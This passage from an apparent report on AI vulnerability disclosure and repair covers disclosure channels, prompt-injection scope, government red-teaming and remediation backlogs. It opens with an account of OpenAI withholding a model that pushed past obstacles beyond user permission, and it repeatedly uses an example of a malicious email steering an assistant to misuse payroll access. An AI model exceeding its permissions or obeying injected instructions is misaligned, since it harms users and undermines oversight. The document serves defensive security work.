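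Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from becoming lazy. A model that pushes past obstacles will finish more work, but some of those obstacles are there because the user didn't give permission. OpenAI could have accepted the risk to keep the extra ability, or released the model with restricted access to tools. It chose to avoid the risk by not releasing the model publicly, and to concentrate on later models. It announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has presented new models in the past.

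Neither Rai nor Reporter.gr names the person who made the decision. Both attribute it to the company and quote Jain on the reasons. Under version 2 of the framework, the chief executive or a person he designated would make the final decision on a covered release. He could have designated Jain, but the written procedure doesn't show who decided in this case. Neither account reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether the board reviewed the decision or whether anybody argued for release.

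It is also unclear how far the framework shaped the decision. Deception and exceeding permission are not among its three areas, but they could still matter under it because OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues harmful ends by itself) once the model's cyber abilities are high enough. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the accounts include no test scores or threshold. Outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a limit OpenAI had set beforehand or whether senior staff judged the results too poor after seeing them.

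The decision, whoever made it, shows that internal tests can stop a commercially valuable release. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because a company has more reason to publicise a model it held back than a warning it overruled.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the new model follows users' directions more closely when making slides and documents, and that it did well on a benchmark of professional work. The article doesn't give the model's results on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, so in the terms of the email assistant's matrix, readers know that OpenAI shipped a new version but not what the retest found.

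Somebody also accepts risk at stages before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, and tests their alignment and monitors them closely once its own staff start to use them. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, when no customer had access to the model, so a company that kept its strictest approval for public release would have missed it.

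### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois SB 315 requires the AI developers it covers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An outside audit adds a check that doesn't depend on the chief executive's choice of advisers. But under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the company brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants them and suitable ones are available.

An annual audit is too slow to stop a particular release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so an auditor would usually examine decisions about models that customers were already using or had stopped using. Expecting an audit might still make executives more careful about what they sign.

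An auditor with access to the internal records on GPT-6.1 Astra could establish who made the decision, what the advisory group recommended and whether OpenAI had set its threshold before seeing the results. Without them, she would have to rely on the same published statements as the press.

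## What changes when the tester or the maker of the model is another organisation?

Outside auditors depend on the records a developer shows them, and a company that rents a language model depends on its supplier in a similar way. Its testers may prove that the model follows instructions in a malicious email, but they can't retrain the model and may not know when the supplier changes it. An independent researcher who finds a weakness in somebody else's product can't change the product and, like the company, has to get another organisation to act.

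### What each organisation can fix

Suppose three organisations are involved in the email assistant. A model maker trains the language model and runs it on its own servers. An application developer builds the assistant around that model and sells it. The company with the payroll system deploys the assistant and decides which mailboxes and systems to connect to it. Each organisation can treat some weaknesses much better than it can treat others.

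| Weakness | Model maker | Application developer | Deploying company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeys instructions in an email | Train it to resist them; filter inputs on its servers | Strip links; keep the part that reads mail away from tools | Disconnect payroll; warn staff |
| Someone planted false data in the model's training material | Clean the data and retrain | Switch to another model | Stop using the assistant for the tasks affected |
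| The assistant can do more than its job requires | Very little | Offer narrower permissions | Grant only the permissions it needs |
| The model maker's logs hold confidential mail | Store less | Send less text to the model | Turn logging off if the contract allows it; exclude some mailboxes |

The deploying company can usually act first, though its measures tend to be blunt. The model maker's fix would help every customer but takes the longest. The company should therefore disconnect payroll while it waits for that fix, even though the weakness is in someone else's model.

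If the testers report a finding only to the company that deployed the application, the application developer's other customers remain exposed. The testers should also send the finding to the developer, which may need to pass it on to the model maker, and details can get lost on the way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that model makers need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and sometimes the user's location. The same model may be available on the maker's website, through a programming interface and inside other firms' products. An employee of the deploying company may know only the name on the screen, so the application developer has to add the rest.

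### Arranging and checking responsibility

In the "Arrange responsibility" step of the OWASP AI Exchange's risk analysis method, the organisation decides who must address each threat. By default, this is whoever builds and deploys the system, but those may be different organisations, and a third may host the model. A customer and a hosting provider share responsibility for all the controls on the hosted part. The Exchange suggests that they record how they divide it in a responsibility matrix, like the one for teams inside a company but with organisations instead of job titles.

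Much of the matrix follows from who trains the model and who runs it. If a supplier trains the model, the customer has to choose the supplier carefully, check that the model it receives is genuine, and get assurance that the supplier guards against poisoned data. A customer that trains the model further must prevent poisoning during that training and address the risk that the original model was already poisoned. A supplier that runs the model must protect it from tampering while it operates. The customer remains responsible for any of its own document collections that the model searches, whoever supplied the model.

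The Exchange also says that model suppliers do most of the work of preventing prompt injection. This fairly describes who can train a model, but it is a risky basis for dividing responsibility because adaptive attacks have beaten most published defences, including those trained into the model. The application developer and the deploying company should therefore each plan for the supplier's defence to fail. The matrix would then have three entries for prompt injection, one for each organisation.

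In the next step, "Verify external responsibilities", the organisation seeks assurance that the others are doing their part, for example through regular audits. A small customer is unlikely to be able to audit a large model maker, but it can ask for independent test results on the version it rents, notice before that version changes, and a contact for security reports with a promised response time. If the contract permits, its testers can also resend the malicious email after each change to check whether the old attack still succeeds, although this doesn't show how the supplier works.

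If a supplier won't explain how it handles a risk, the Exchange gives the customer three options: accept the risk, add its own mitigations or avoid the supplier. In the payroll assistant's case, the company can easily add a mitigation because it controls the permissions. A company worried about poisoned training data can test for odd behaviour, but an attacker may have hidden the behaviour behind a trigger that no tester would think to try. The company may therefore have to either accept the risk or find another supplier.

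A contract can share the financial risk by requiring the supplier to pay for a loss, but it can't transfer the deploying company's duty to answer to the employees whose wages went missing.

### Reporting a weakness from outside

An outside finder usually has no contract with the maker. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities as a process in which the finder tells the maker first and gives it enough time to address the problem before the public learns about it. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the maker receives reports from outsiders and publishes information about fixes, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how it investigates and repairs the vulnerability internally.

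Together, they lead to a process roughly like this:

1. The maker publishes a contact and a policy that says which systems people may test and how (29147).
2. The finder sends a report, and the maker acknowledges it (29147).
3. The maker's engineers repeat the attack and work out which products and versions have the weakness (30111).
4. They develop a fix and test it (30111).
5. The maker releases the fix and publishes an advisory that tells users what to do (both standards).
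6. The maker watches for signs that the fix has failed or caused new problems (30111).

After the second step, the finder may only have to answer questions. The maker rates the finding, chooses the treatment and decides when the work is done. The finder's influence comes mostly from being able to publish the finding.

Finders also take a legal risk, because testing a system without permission can look like an attack on it. CISA and partner agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere advise suppliers to run disclosure programmes so that researchers know how to report weaknesses without fear of undue legal action. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) says that without accepted rules for disclosure, organisations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their AI systems. An outside report takes that choice away, which may explain some of the hostility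 finders meet.

CPO Magazine, a trade publication, summarises official guidance that recommends publishing the advisory in a machine-readable format on a page that needs no login or payment. The guidance also covers when a vulnerability needs a CVE number, which customers can use to check whether two warnings concern the same weakness. It suggests that organisations expecting regular reports consider becoming authorised to assign these numbers themselves.

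How much detail to publish is harder to decide. CSET's *Securing AI* argues that disclosures of machine-learning vulnerabilities should include a working attack more often. Many of these systems are tailored to their users, and research attacks often ignore practical obstacles such as gaining access, so customers can't easily tell from a description whether an attack would work on their own system. That is a good reason to give them a working attack to test with. But a scammer could also use a published attack, such as a malicious email, so when a weakness has no complete fix, it may be better to share the attack privately with affected customers.

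The timing of disclosure is also less clear for AI than for traditional software. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* says that makers and researchers of traditional software have mostly settled on giving the maker some time before wider publication, but that many disclosure disputes have no single right answer. A maker that hosts its own model can change it for everyone at once, without waiting for customers to install anything. But if retraining only partly fixes the weakness, waiting for a complete fix delays telling customers to restrict the assistant's permissions. The finder and the maker could agree to publish once customers can take a useful protective step, even if the model still has the weakness.

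CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* covers a related case, where a maker has confirmed a vulnerability but set no date for a patch. CERT/CC considers it acceptable for the finder to publish, but recommends sending the maker a draft of the advisory first.

### How many AI companies accept reports?

Many AI companies haven't taken the first step of this process. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and found no way to report vulnerabilities to 96 of them (36%). The other 168 had a bug bounty, a disclosure policy without payment or, in some cases, little more than an email address. Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

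Piao and colleagues then sorted the companies by their approach. They call 46 "proactive", because these companies say which AI reports they want, and 115 "silent". The remaining 103 are "restrictive", meaning they either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. Since 96 companies had no channel, outright refusals are probably rare. A finder is much more likely to encounter a silent company, and then has to guess whether it treats a prompt injection as an ordinary security vulnerability.

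Model makers are typically in the proactive group, while many companies that sell applications built on generative AI are silent. This is a problem for someone who finds a flaw in the email assistant. The finder sees the application and would naturally report to its developer, which is less likely than the model's maker to have said anything about prompt injection.

A policy doesn't guarantee a useful response. Piao and colleagues summarise earlier research in which bug hunters complained about slow responses, disputes over severity and a lack of feedback. The study of 264 companies examined the commitments in their policies but didn't test how the companies respond.

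### What CERT/CC learned from coordinating

According to its overview, CERT/CC helps finders and makers who are new to disclosure, finders who can't reach the maker, and finders who suspect that several makers' products have the same vulnerability. It can contact the makers and coordinate publication, but it can't make them fix their products.

Its staff were thinking about machine learning before chatbots became popular. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received identifiers, as software vulnerabilities do. It isn't obvious what such an identifier should refer to. An outdated copy of FFmpeg is a specific version of one program, but the tendency to obey instructions in an email is common to many models and varies in strength between them.

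In an early case, the security firm Skylight Cyber found a vulnerability in Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. CERT/CC published a note about it, but the vulnerability never received a CVE number. Cattell and colleagues could name only two CVE records for machine-learning systems in 2024, and concluded that the existing system had little precedent for judging the impact of such vulnerabilities.

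Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports that Carnegie Mellon University, which runs CERT/CC, decided in the summer of 2023 that AI needed its own response team. Citing a 2024 paper by CERT/CC's Allen Householder and others, Longpre and colleagues write that CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities within their existing processes. They add that people who report AI flaws still rarely use these organisations. AI researchers were less likely than software security specialists to know the coordinators existed.

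CERT/CC will now assign CVE numbers to some AI vulnerabilities. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (July 2026), Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the response team and advises the FLARE-AI project, says the team can issue both CVE numbers and public notes to tell tool makers, integrators and users about a flaw. The team still decides case by case whether a report warrants this.

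The shared record of AI vulnerabilities is still small. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counted 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports on the website of the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection. A company that searched it for warnings about its supplier's latest model would probably find nothing, and could easily take that as a sign that the model was secure.

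### One flaw in many models

An attack can affect many products because they all use the same model, or because the same attack works on models from different makers. If the products share a model, its maker may be able to fix the problem for all of them. If the models come from different makers, each maker has to develop and test its own fix, and some will finish months before others.

It is hard to choose a publication date when an attack works on models from several makers. Suppose three makers are affected, and they need two weeks, ten weeks and an unknown time to respond. If the first maker publishes an advisory when its fix is ready, attackers will try the method on the other two models. If everyone waits for the third maker, customers of all three learn nothing for months. A coordinator can set a common date and tell the slowest maker that the date won't change, which at least gives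 that maker a reason to hurry.

Telling more organisations also makes a leak more likely. Suppose 40 makers and integrators receive the details, and each independently has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. To reduce this risk, a coordinator might tell the model makers first and the integrators shortly before publication, even though the integrators could add their own defences if they knew sooner.

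At present, whoever finds a vulnerability usually has to notify every affected maker. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The finder must therefore fill in a separate form for each maker, and even then the reports may achieve little. Piao and colleagues cite researchers who reported that a single invisible piece of text encoding could disrupt several companies' commercial language systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the makers did not introduce fixes at the time.

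### A shared reporting form

According to Carnegie Mellon University, a 2024 workshop on independent evaluation of AI called for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes for AI, and better ways to share information about flaws. FLARE-AI, an open-source website whose design Longpre and colleagues published in 2026, is meant to provide a standard report and a way to share it. Anyone can use it to write one report and send it to several organisations.

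Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security coordinators and public databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. The forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's bug bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS. A finder who had to notify several recipients would enter much of the same information repeatedly under different headings.

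In FLARE-AI, a "flaw" is any behaviour that lets someone violate a safety or security policy, or that has other undesirable effects, whether or not an attacker is involved. The form therefore accepts reports of any such flaw and sorts them by whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site directs the person to the proper authorities and doesn't process the report, because even holding the evidence may be a crime.

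For other reports, the answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are compulsory, and finders can fill in up to 30 to give more detail. This was a compromise between finders, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted enough information to triage the report. The site then produces a file that other organisations' software can read.

The finder can download the report and send it privately, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If the report names a particular model, the site adds the relevant recipients to the list. By default the site doesn't store reports, which avoids creating a large collection of unfixed weaknesses for attackers to steal. If the finder sends the report to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure, CERT/CC staff can look for the same weakness in other makers' products, which a finder who tested only one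 model couldn't do.

The evidence that this works is limited so far. Between June and August 2025, the designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Some were security researchers who used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They found ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers corrected. These sessions probably improved the form, but they can't show whether people will report more flaws or makers will fix them faster. Longpre and colleagues leave the effects on reporting, triage and coordination to future research.

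The consultation also included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which would receive many of the reports. Their involvement should make the reports easier for these companies to process, but it does not oblige the companies to act. An easier form could also bring them more reports than they can check.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

A finder can use the right form and still have the report rejected because the maker doesn't regard the problem as a vulnerability. This happens most often with jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues recorded how often policies accept different types of report:

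| Type of report | In scope |
|---|---|
| Breach of a traditional security goal, such as access to data | 91% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| False statements by the model | 17% |

These percentages must describe the minority of companies with a stated position, since only 48 of the 264 mention AI vulnerabilities. A finder therefore shouldn't assume that 71% of AI companies would accept the malicious email.

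The dispute is partly about definitions. Under CERT/CC's definition, the answer depends on whether a rule against explaining how to make a weapon, for example, counts as a security policy. Piao and colleagues describe one school of thought in which only the outcome matters, so an input that leaks confidential data is a vulnerability whether the target is a database or a language model. The malicious email clearly qualifies, but a user who talks a chatbot into writing something rude has stolen nothing and harmed no other user.

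Companies also have practical reasons to leave jailbreaks out. People can produce endless variations, and a company that paid for each one might spend its budget on examples of a weakness it already knows about. It would also struggle to keep a promise to repair every reported vulnerability if it couldn't patch each variation.

These reasons are weaker when the forbidden answer could help somebody hurt a third party. The model's maker may have justified its release partly by citing safeguards against such answers. A jailbreak that reliably gets past them undermines the release decision, and the people who accepted the residual risk need to know about it. It would make sense to pay for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous requests and to collect single bad answers through an ordinary feedback form.

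The three large developers partly follow this pattern by using separate channels. The table draws on the comparison by Longpre and colleagues.

| Company | Channel for vulnerabilities | Other channels | Anonymous vulnerability reports | Required fields for vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Disclosure programme on HackerOne | Separate model safety bounty, expanded in August 2024 | Yes | 5 |
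| Google | AI vulnerability reward programme | Separate channels for content violations | No | 8–9 |
| OpenAI | Bug bounty on Bugcrowd | Form for reporting harmful content | No | 4 |

Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them in its reward programme. Reports of the fourth, content violations, go elsewhere. "Out of scope" can therefore mean that a different team wants the report, though the finder may lose the payment and the promise of a reply. Some of OpenAI's reporting channels overlap. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, or didn't know which one fitted a particular flaw.

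The companies' priorities also differ from the problems the public reports. Piao and colleagues linked 320 incidents in a public database to 47 of the companies and found that most concerned harmful or misleading content, while the companies' policies, like academic research, concentrate on technical attacks. This doesn't show that the companies have the wrong priorities, because many of the database's entries come from journalists and users, who are more likely to notice an offensive answer than a stolen model. But it does suggest that someone harmed by an AI system's output will often find that the best-organised reporting channel is meant for technical attacks.

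### When the outside tester is a government

Government testers don't work for the developer, but the developer cooperates with them, so they have more access than an independent finder. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described such work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute.

OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have controlled the systems the agent had access to during a session. The demonstrated attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of receiving the report.

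The British testers examined OpenAI's safeguards against the use of its models for biological weapons, and sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI said that some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and others to more training for its classifiers, the models that detect forbidden requests. The testers and OpenAI repeated the cycle of attack and repair, so this work has no single figure to compare with the one-day repair time for ChatGPT Agent.

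Anthropic let the two institutes test prototypes of its safeguards before deployment. The company said that one of their jailbreaks, which worked across many kinds of request, led it to redesign part of the safeguards instead of blocking only that attack.

A one-day repair is plausible for ordinary software vulnerabilities in a product that OpenAI runs on its own servers. But the figure comes from OpenAI, which made the fix and chose what to publish about it. For an independent check, CAISI would have to say when it sent the report, when it repeated the attack and which variants it tried. The figure is also weak evidence of how quickly a stranger's report would reach the right people, since CAISI's testers already knew whom to contact.

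## What happens when weaknesses are found faster than they are fixed?

When CAISI reported its attack on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had two vulnerabilities to fix and says it fixed them in one business day. A company that receives 80 findings a month has to make some of them wait. Separating testing from repair makes a backlog more likely because testers and engineers often have separate budgets, so a manager can double the testing without hiring anyone to make repairs. The number of open weaknesses may then rise even if both teams do their jobs well.

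### How a backlog grows

Suppose a company's testers produce 40 findings a month and its engineers can deal with 30, so the backlog grows by 10 a month. The testers then adopt an AI tool that doubles their output to 80. If the engineers still deal with 30, the backlog grows by 50 a month, or 600 a year. If the queue is empty when the testers adopt the tool and the engineers work in order of arrival, a finding that arrives a year later will wait 20 months.

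Some findings need no repair because they are false, repeat an earlier finding or describe a risk that the company accepts. If triage shows that only 30% of the 80 monthly findings need repair, the engineers receive 24, which is within their capacity of 30, so the queue does not grow. They can keep up as long as no more than 37.5% of the findings need repair.

Triage also takes time, often from the same engineers who make the repairs. Suppose they have 60 working days in total and each repair takes two, which allows 30 repairs. If checking a finding takes a quarter of a day, checking 80 findings takes 20 days and leaves time for only 20 repairs.

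| Findings per month | Share needing work | Repairs needed | Repairs possible | Backlog growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 | 30 | 120 |
| 80 | 100% | 80 | 30 | 600 |
| 80 | 30%, and others do the triage | 24 | 30 | None |
| 80 | 30%, and the engineers do the triage | 24 | 20 | 48 |

The company in the last row could stabilise its queue by having the testers check their findings before sending them. The testers would produce fewer findings, but the engineers would get back 20 days a month.

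### A model of an overloaded company

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, builds a mathematical model of the same problem. It represents a company as a network of connected systems, each with some undiscovered vulnerabilities and a limited capacity for repair. Developers keep introducing new vulnerabilities, and AI multiplies the rate at which people discover them. Over a short period, a system's backlog stays under control only if

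θ × k × λ × U < μ

where U is the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities, λ is the share of them that people would normally find each month, k is the AI speed-up, θ is the share of discoveries that need work and μ is the number of repairs the engineers can make each month. In the invented company, λ × U is 40, θ is 0.3 and μ is 30, so the queue stays stable as long as k is below 2.5. The new tool doubled discovery, which leaves some room. A tool that tripled it would not.

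Over a longer period, findings must arrive more slowly on average than they can be fixed, or the backlog will keep growing. A better tool may cause only a temporary surge in findings, because once it has found the old vulnerabilities, it can find new ones only as fast as developers introduce them. This is less reassuring for language models than for ordinary software, because testers can keep finding new wordings that exploit the same weakness. If a company counts every successful prompt injection as a separate finding, the surge may never end.

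Faghani also assumes that an overload makes each open vulnerability more dangerous. Triage staff with more work than they can handle rank findings less accurately, so serious ones wait behind minor ones. Attackers may also use AI. If a repair takes 30 days and attackers need 20 days to develop a working attack, the system is exposed for 10 days. If AI makes the attackers four times faster, they need 5 days and the exposure lasts 25, even though the repair still takes 30.

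The simulations covered 260 systems over 70 time steps. As discovery accelerated, both the backlog and the number of compromised systems grew. Faghani then compared defences for a company whose systems connect mainly through a few hubs, with discovery at eight times the normal rate. Doubling repair capacity gave a risk score of 0.657, segmentation (weakening the connections between systems by 60%) gave 0.828, and the two together gave 0.623. Faster repair alone therefore left less risk than segmentation alone, although Faghani claims in the abstract that segmentation can work better in such networks.

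The simulation used harsh settings, and even with both defences, attackers took over a fifth of the company's systems, weighted by importance, within three time steps. No company supplied the data, and Faghani presents the simulation as a check on how the model behaves, not as a measurement of real risk. It does give a company a list of quantities to measure, most of which it could get from its own ticket and release records.

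### Real findings that triage throws away

Triage solved the invented company's backlog problem by removing 56 of its 80 monthly findings, but this works only if those 56 needed no repair. If the triage staff wrongly dismiss 10% of the findings that do need work, about 29 real weaknesses a year leave the queue unfixed. These dismissals also improve the backlog figures, because a dismissed finding counts as closed just as a repaired one does.

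A second person could recheck a random sample of dismissals. In this example, the staff dismiss about 58 findings a month, roughly 4% of them wrongly, so rechecking 20 a month would catch about ten mistakes a year. That would miss most of the wrongly dismissed findings but would be enough to show that there is a problem. The company should also tell the original tester about each dismissal so that she can object.

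*Agentic VM* (Arifin, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes automated triage by a group of AI agents, which reduced 3,983 scanner findings to 82 high-priority ones. The tested version filtered out vulnerabilities with a CVSS score below 7.0. This rule would probably drop weaknesses that only help other attacks, such as a leaked system prompt. The system cuts the number of findings to read by 98%, but somebody would have to investigate a sample of the other 3,901 to learn what it misses.

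When a vulnerability has no official score, the system predicts the missing CVSS metrics, and Arifin and colleagues report 89.3% accuracy. If that figure applied to each of the eight metrics separately and the errors were independent, the system would get all eight right only about 40% of the time (0.893⁸). It can send its least confident predictions to a person, which should help but takes reviewers' time.

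### How many AI findings get fixed?

The best-known figures on how often weaknesses in AI systems are fixed come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 of Cobalt's tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of the findings on AI and language-model applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had resolved 38% of those high-risk AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of test.

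That was still an improvement on the 21% in the previous edition. Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot* compared that 21% with a 69% repair rate for serious findings across all the company's tests. The new edition has no equally direct comparison. It reports that a typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings, but the rate for all findings pooled together can be very different, because a few large customers may leave many findings open. The report's other overall figure, 52%, covers findings of every severity.

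All of this data comes from a vendor, Cobalt, though another firm analysed it. The sample leaves out organisations that test their own systems, hire one of Cobalt's competitors or don't test at all, so large AI developers with permanent red teams may hardly appear in it. Cobalt also benefits from alarming numbers, and its *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) rounds the share of high-risk AI vulnerabilities left unresolved up from 62% (38% were resolved) to two out of three.

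The low rate has several possible explanations. Some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, have no complete fix. AI tests are also fairly new, so customers may have had less time to act on the findings. For some open findings, the owner may have knowingly accepted the risk, or reduced it by removing a permission without updating the record. The repair rate alone therefore doesn't show how many findings were neglected.

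No independent organisation appears to have published a comparable repair rate for AI systems, so the 38% figure is reasonable evidence that Cobalt's customers leave many serious AI findings open, but weak evidence about other organisations.

### Reports and patches in Project Glasswing

The public record is larger for ordinary software. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities in important programs. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with May figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and from a copy of the dashboard's text on an Openwall (2026) mailing list.

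| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and released 532 more patches, about one for every six or seven reports. The share of reports with patches will probably rise, since many of the reports are recent. But in May some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

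VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) explains that the 217 are findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every reported vulnerability for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so each has an interest in its own count.

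VulnCheck also compares the fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because nobody has sent them nearly 33,000 of those. Most of the unsent candidates are waiting for someone to check them, so the longest queue comes before the repair stage. Anthropic calls human triage the rate-limiting step and says some confirmed vulnerabilities remain unreported for lack of capacity.

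Organisations seem to fix vulnerabilities faster when they find them themselves. In May, Anthropic said that companies using its Claude Security product had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributed the speed largely to the fact that they were fixing their own code. It didn't say how many vulnerabilities those companies had found, so it is unclear whether their repairs kept pace with discovery.

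### Reports that only look real

AI has also made false reports easier to write. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) surveys "AI slop", meaning fluent but technically unsound reports and patches. For example, a report may describe an execution path that the program can never take. Triage staff used to treat clear writing as a sign of careful work, but now they often have to investigate before they can tell whether a report is sound.

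One case in the survey is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports to its bug bounty were AI-generated slop and about 5% were valid. The remaining three quarters were neither, so AI explains only part of the burden. At that rate, maintainers check about 20 reports for each real vulnerability. If each check took an hour, they would spend 20 hours before starting on a repair, while the sender of a false report might have spent five minutes on it. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

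During 2026, maintainers' complaints shifted to having too many genuine findings, which Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* attributes to better models. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Accurate reports can still waste maintainers' time when they are duplicates. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same vulnerabilities.

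Maintainers may also reject reports from a capable model. Anthropic now offers a scanning service that sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them, and it had sent nearly 5,000 by November. VulnCheck says curl decided that 19 of one set of 34 reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen couldn't see the post by curl's founder that the figure of 19 comes from.

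Anthropic's dashboard shows a 94.2% rate of true findings. That rate covers only the 17% of candidates that outside security firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and bugs that maintainers won't fix as true. Both this figure and curl's could therefore be accurate, though they seem incompatible. Maintainers care more about the share of reports that lead to a useful repair, which is bound to be lower.

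Exaggerated severity ratings move minor findings ahead of serious ones. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

### More repairs or fewer findings

The most obvious remedy is to hire more engineers. Suppose the invented company has a separate triage team and five engineers, who each make six repairs a month. If it starts triage only after a year of doubled discovery, 30% of the 600 waiting findings, or 180, will need repair. The engineers can make 30 repairs a month, but 24 new ones are needed each month, so they can reduce the backlog by only six a month and will take 30 months to clear it. A sixth engineer would cut that to 15 months. Even when engineers can make repairs faster than new ones are needed, the queue can stay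 dangerously long for years, and a small increase in staff can help much more than it first appears.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August 2026. That number doesn't show how many more vulnerabilities they will fix, because the engineers are divided among three kinds of work and some will have to learn unfamiliar code. Volunteer projects can't reassign staff this way and depend on outside money. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

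Large software makers can quickly increase the number of vulnerabilities they fix. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly release for November fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities, compared with an average of around 100 a month in 2025.

Automated patching could raise repair capacity with fewer new staff. But Ding and colleagues cite studies in which models wrote patches that removed the symptom and left the cause, or that introduced a new weakness. Somebody has to review and retest each patch, so if a tool writes 80 a month and reviewers can check 30, the review backlog grows by 50 a month. Automated patching also suits an outdated copy of FFmpeg better than a prompt injection.

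Other projects limit what they accept privately. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announces that from October 26, curl will take reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities only as public issues and keep the private channel for more serious ones. More than 90% of earlier submissions were below high severity, so the change should free a lot of the security team's time. Anyone will be able to see which minor problems people have already reported and offer a fix, but attackers will see them too, and a reporter who underestimates a serious vulnerability will publish it before a patch exists.

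A company could also pause new testing when its backlog reaches a set limit and have the testers help with retests. This makes sense for a few weeks, but a longer pause leaves weaknesses in place that others may find. According to Hackaday, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases where an AI tool found a security bug and another researcher later found it independently. They now plan to release more often instead of saving up fixes. An attacker with a similar tool could presumably find the same bugs.

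For AI systems, dealing with many findings at once often helps more than handling them one by one. If 40 of the month's 80 findings are different emails that make the assistant misuse its payroll access, the engineers can close all 40 by removing that access. Triage staff should group findings by the permission or component they depend on before estimating how many repairs the company needs.

### Counting the risk removed

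A testing team that has to show a rising number of findings can always produce more of them, and an engineering team that has to show closed tickets will prefer the easy ones. Faghani recommends measuring validated findings fixed, the reduction in how long systems stay exposed, and the risk removed, weighted by the importance of the system. One simple version for a whole programme is

risk removed = sum of (expected loss before treatment − expected loss after it)

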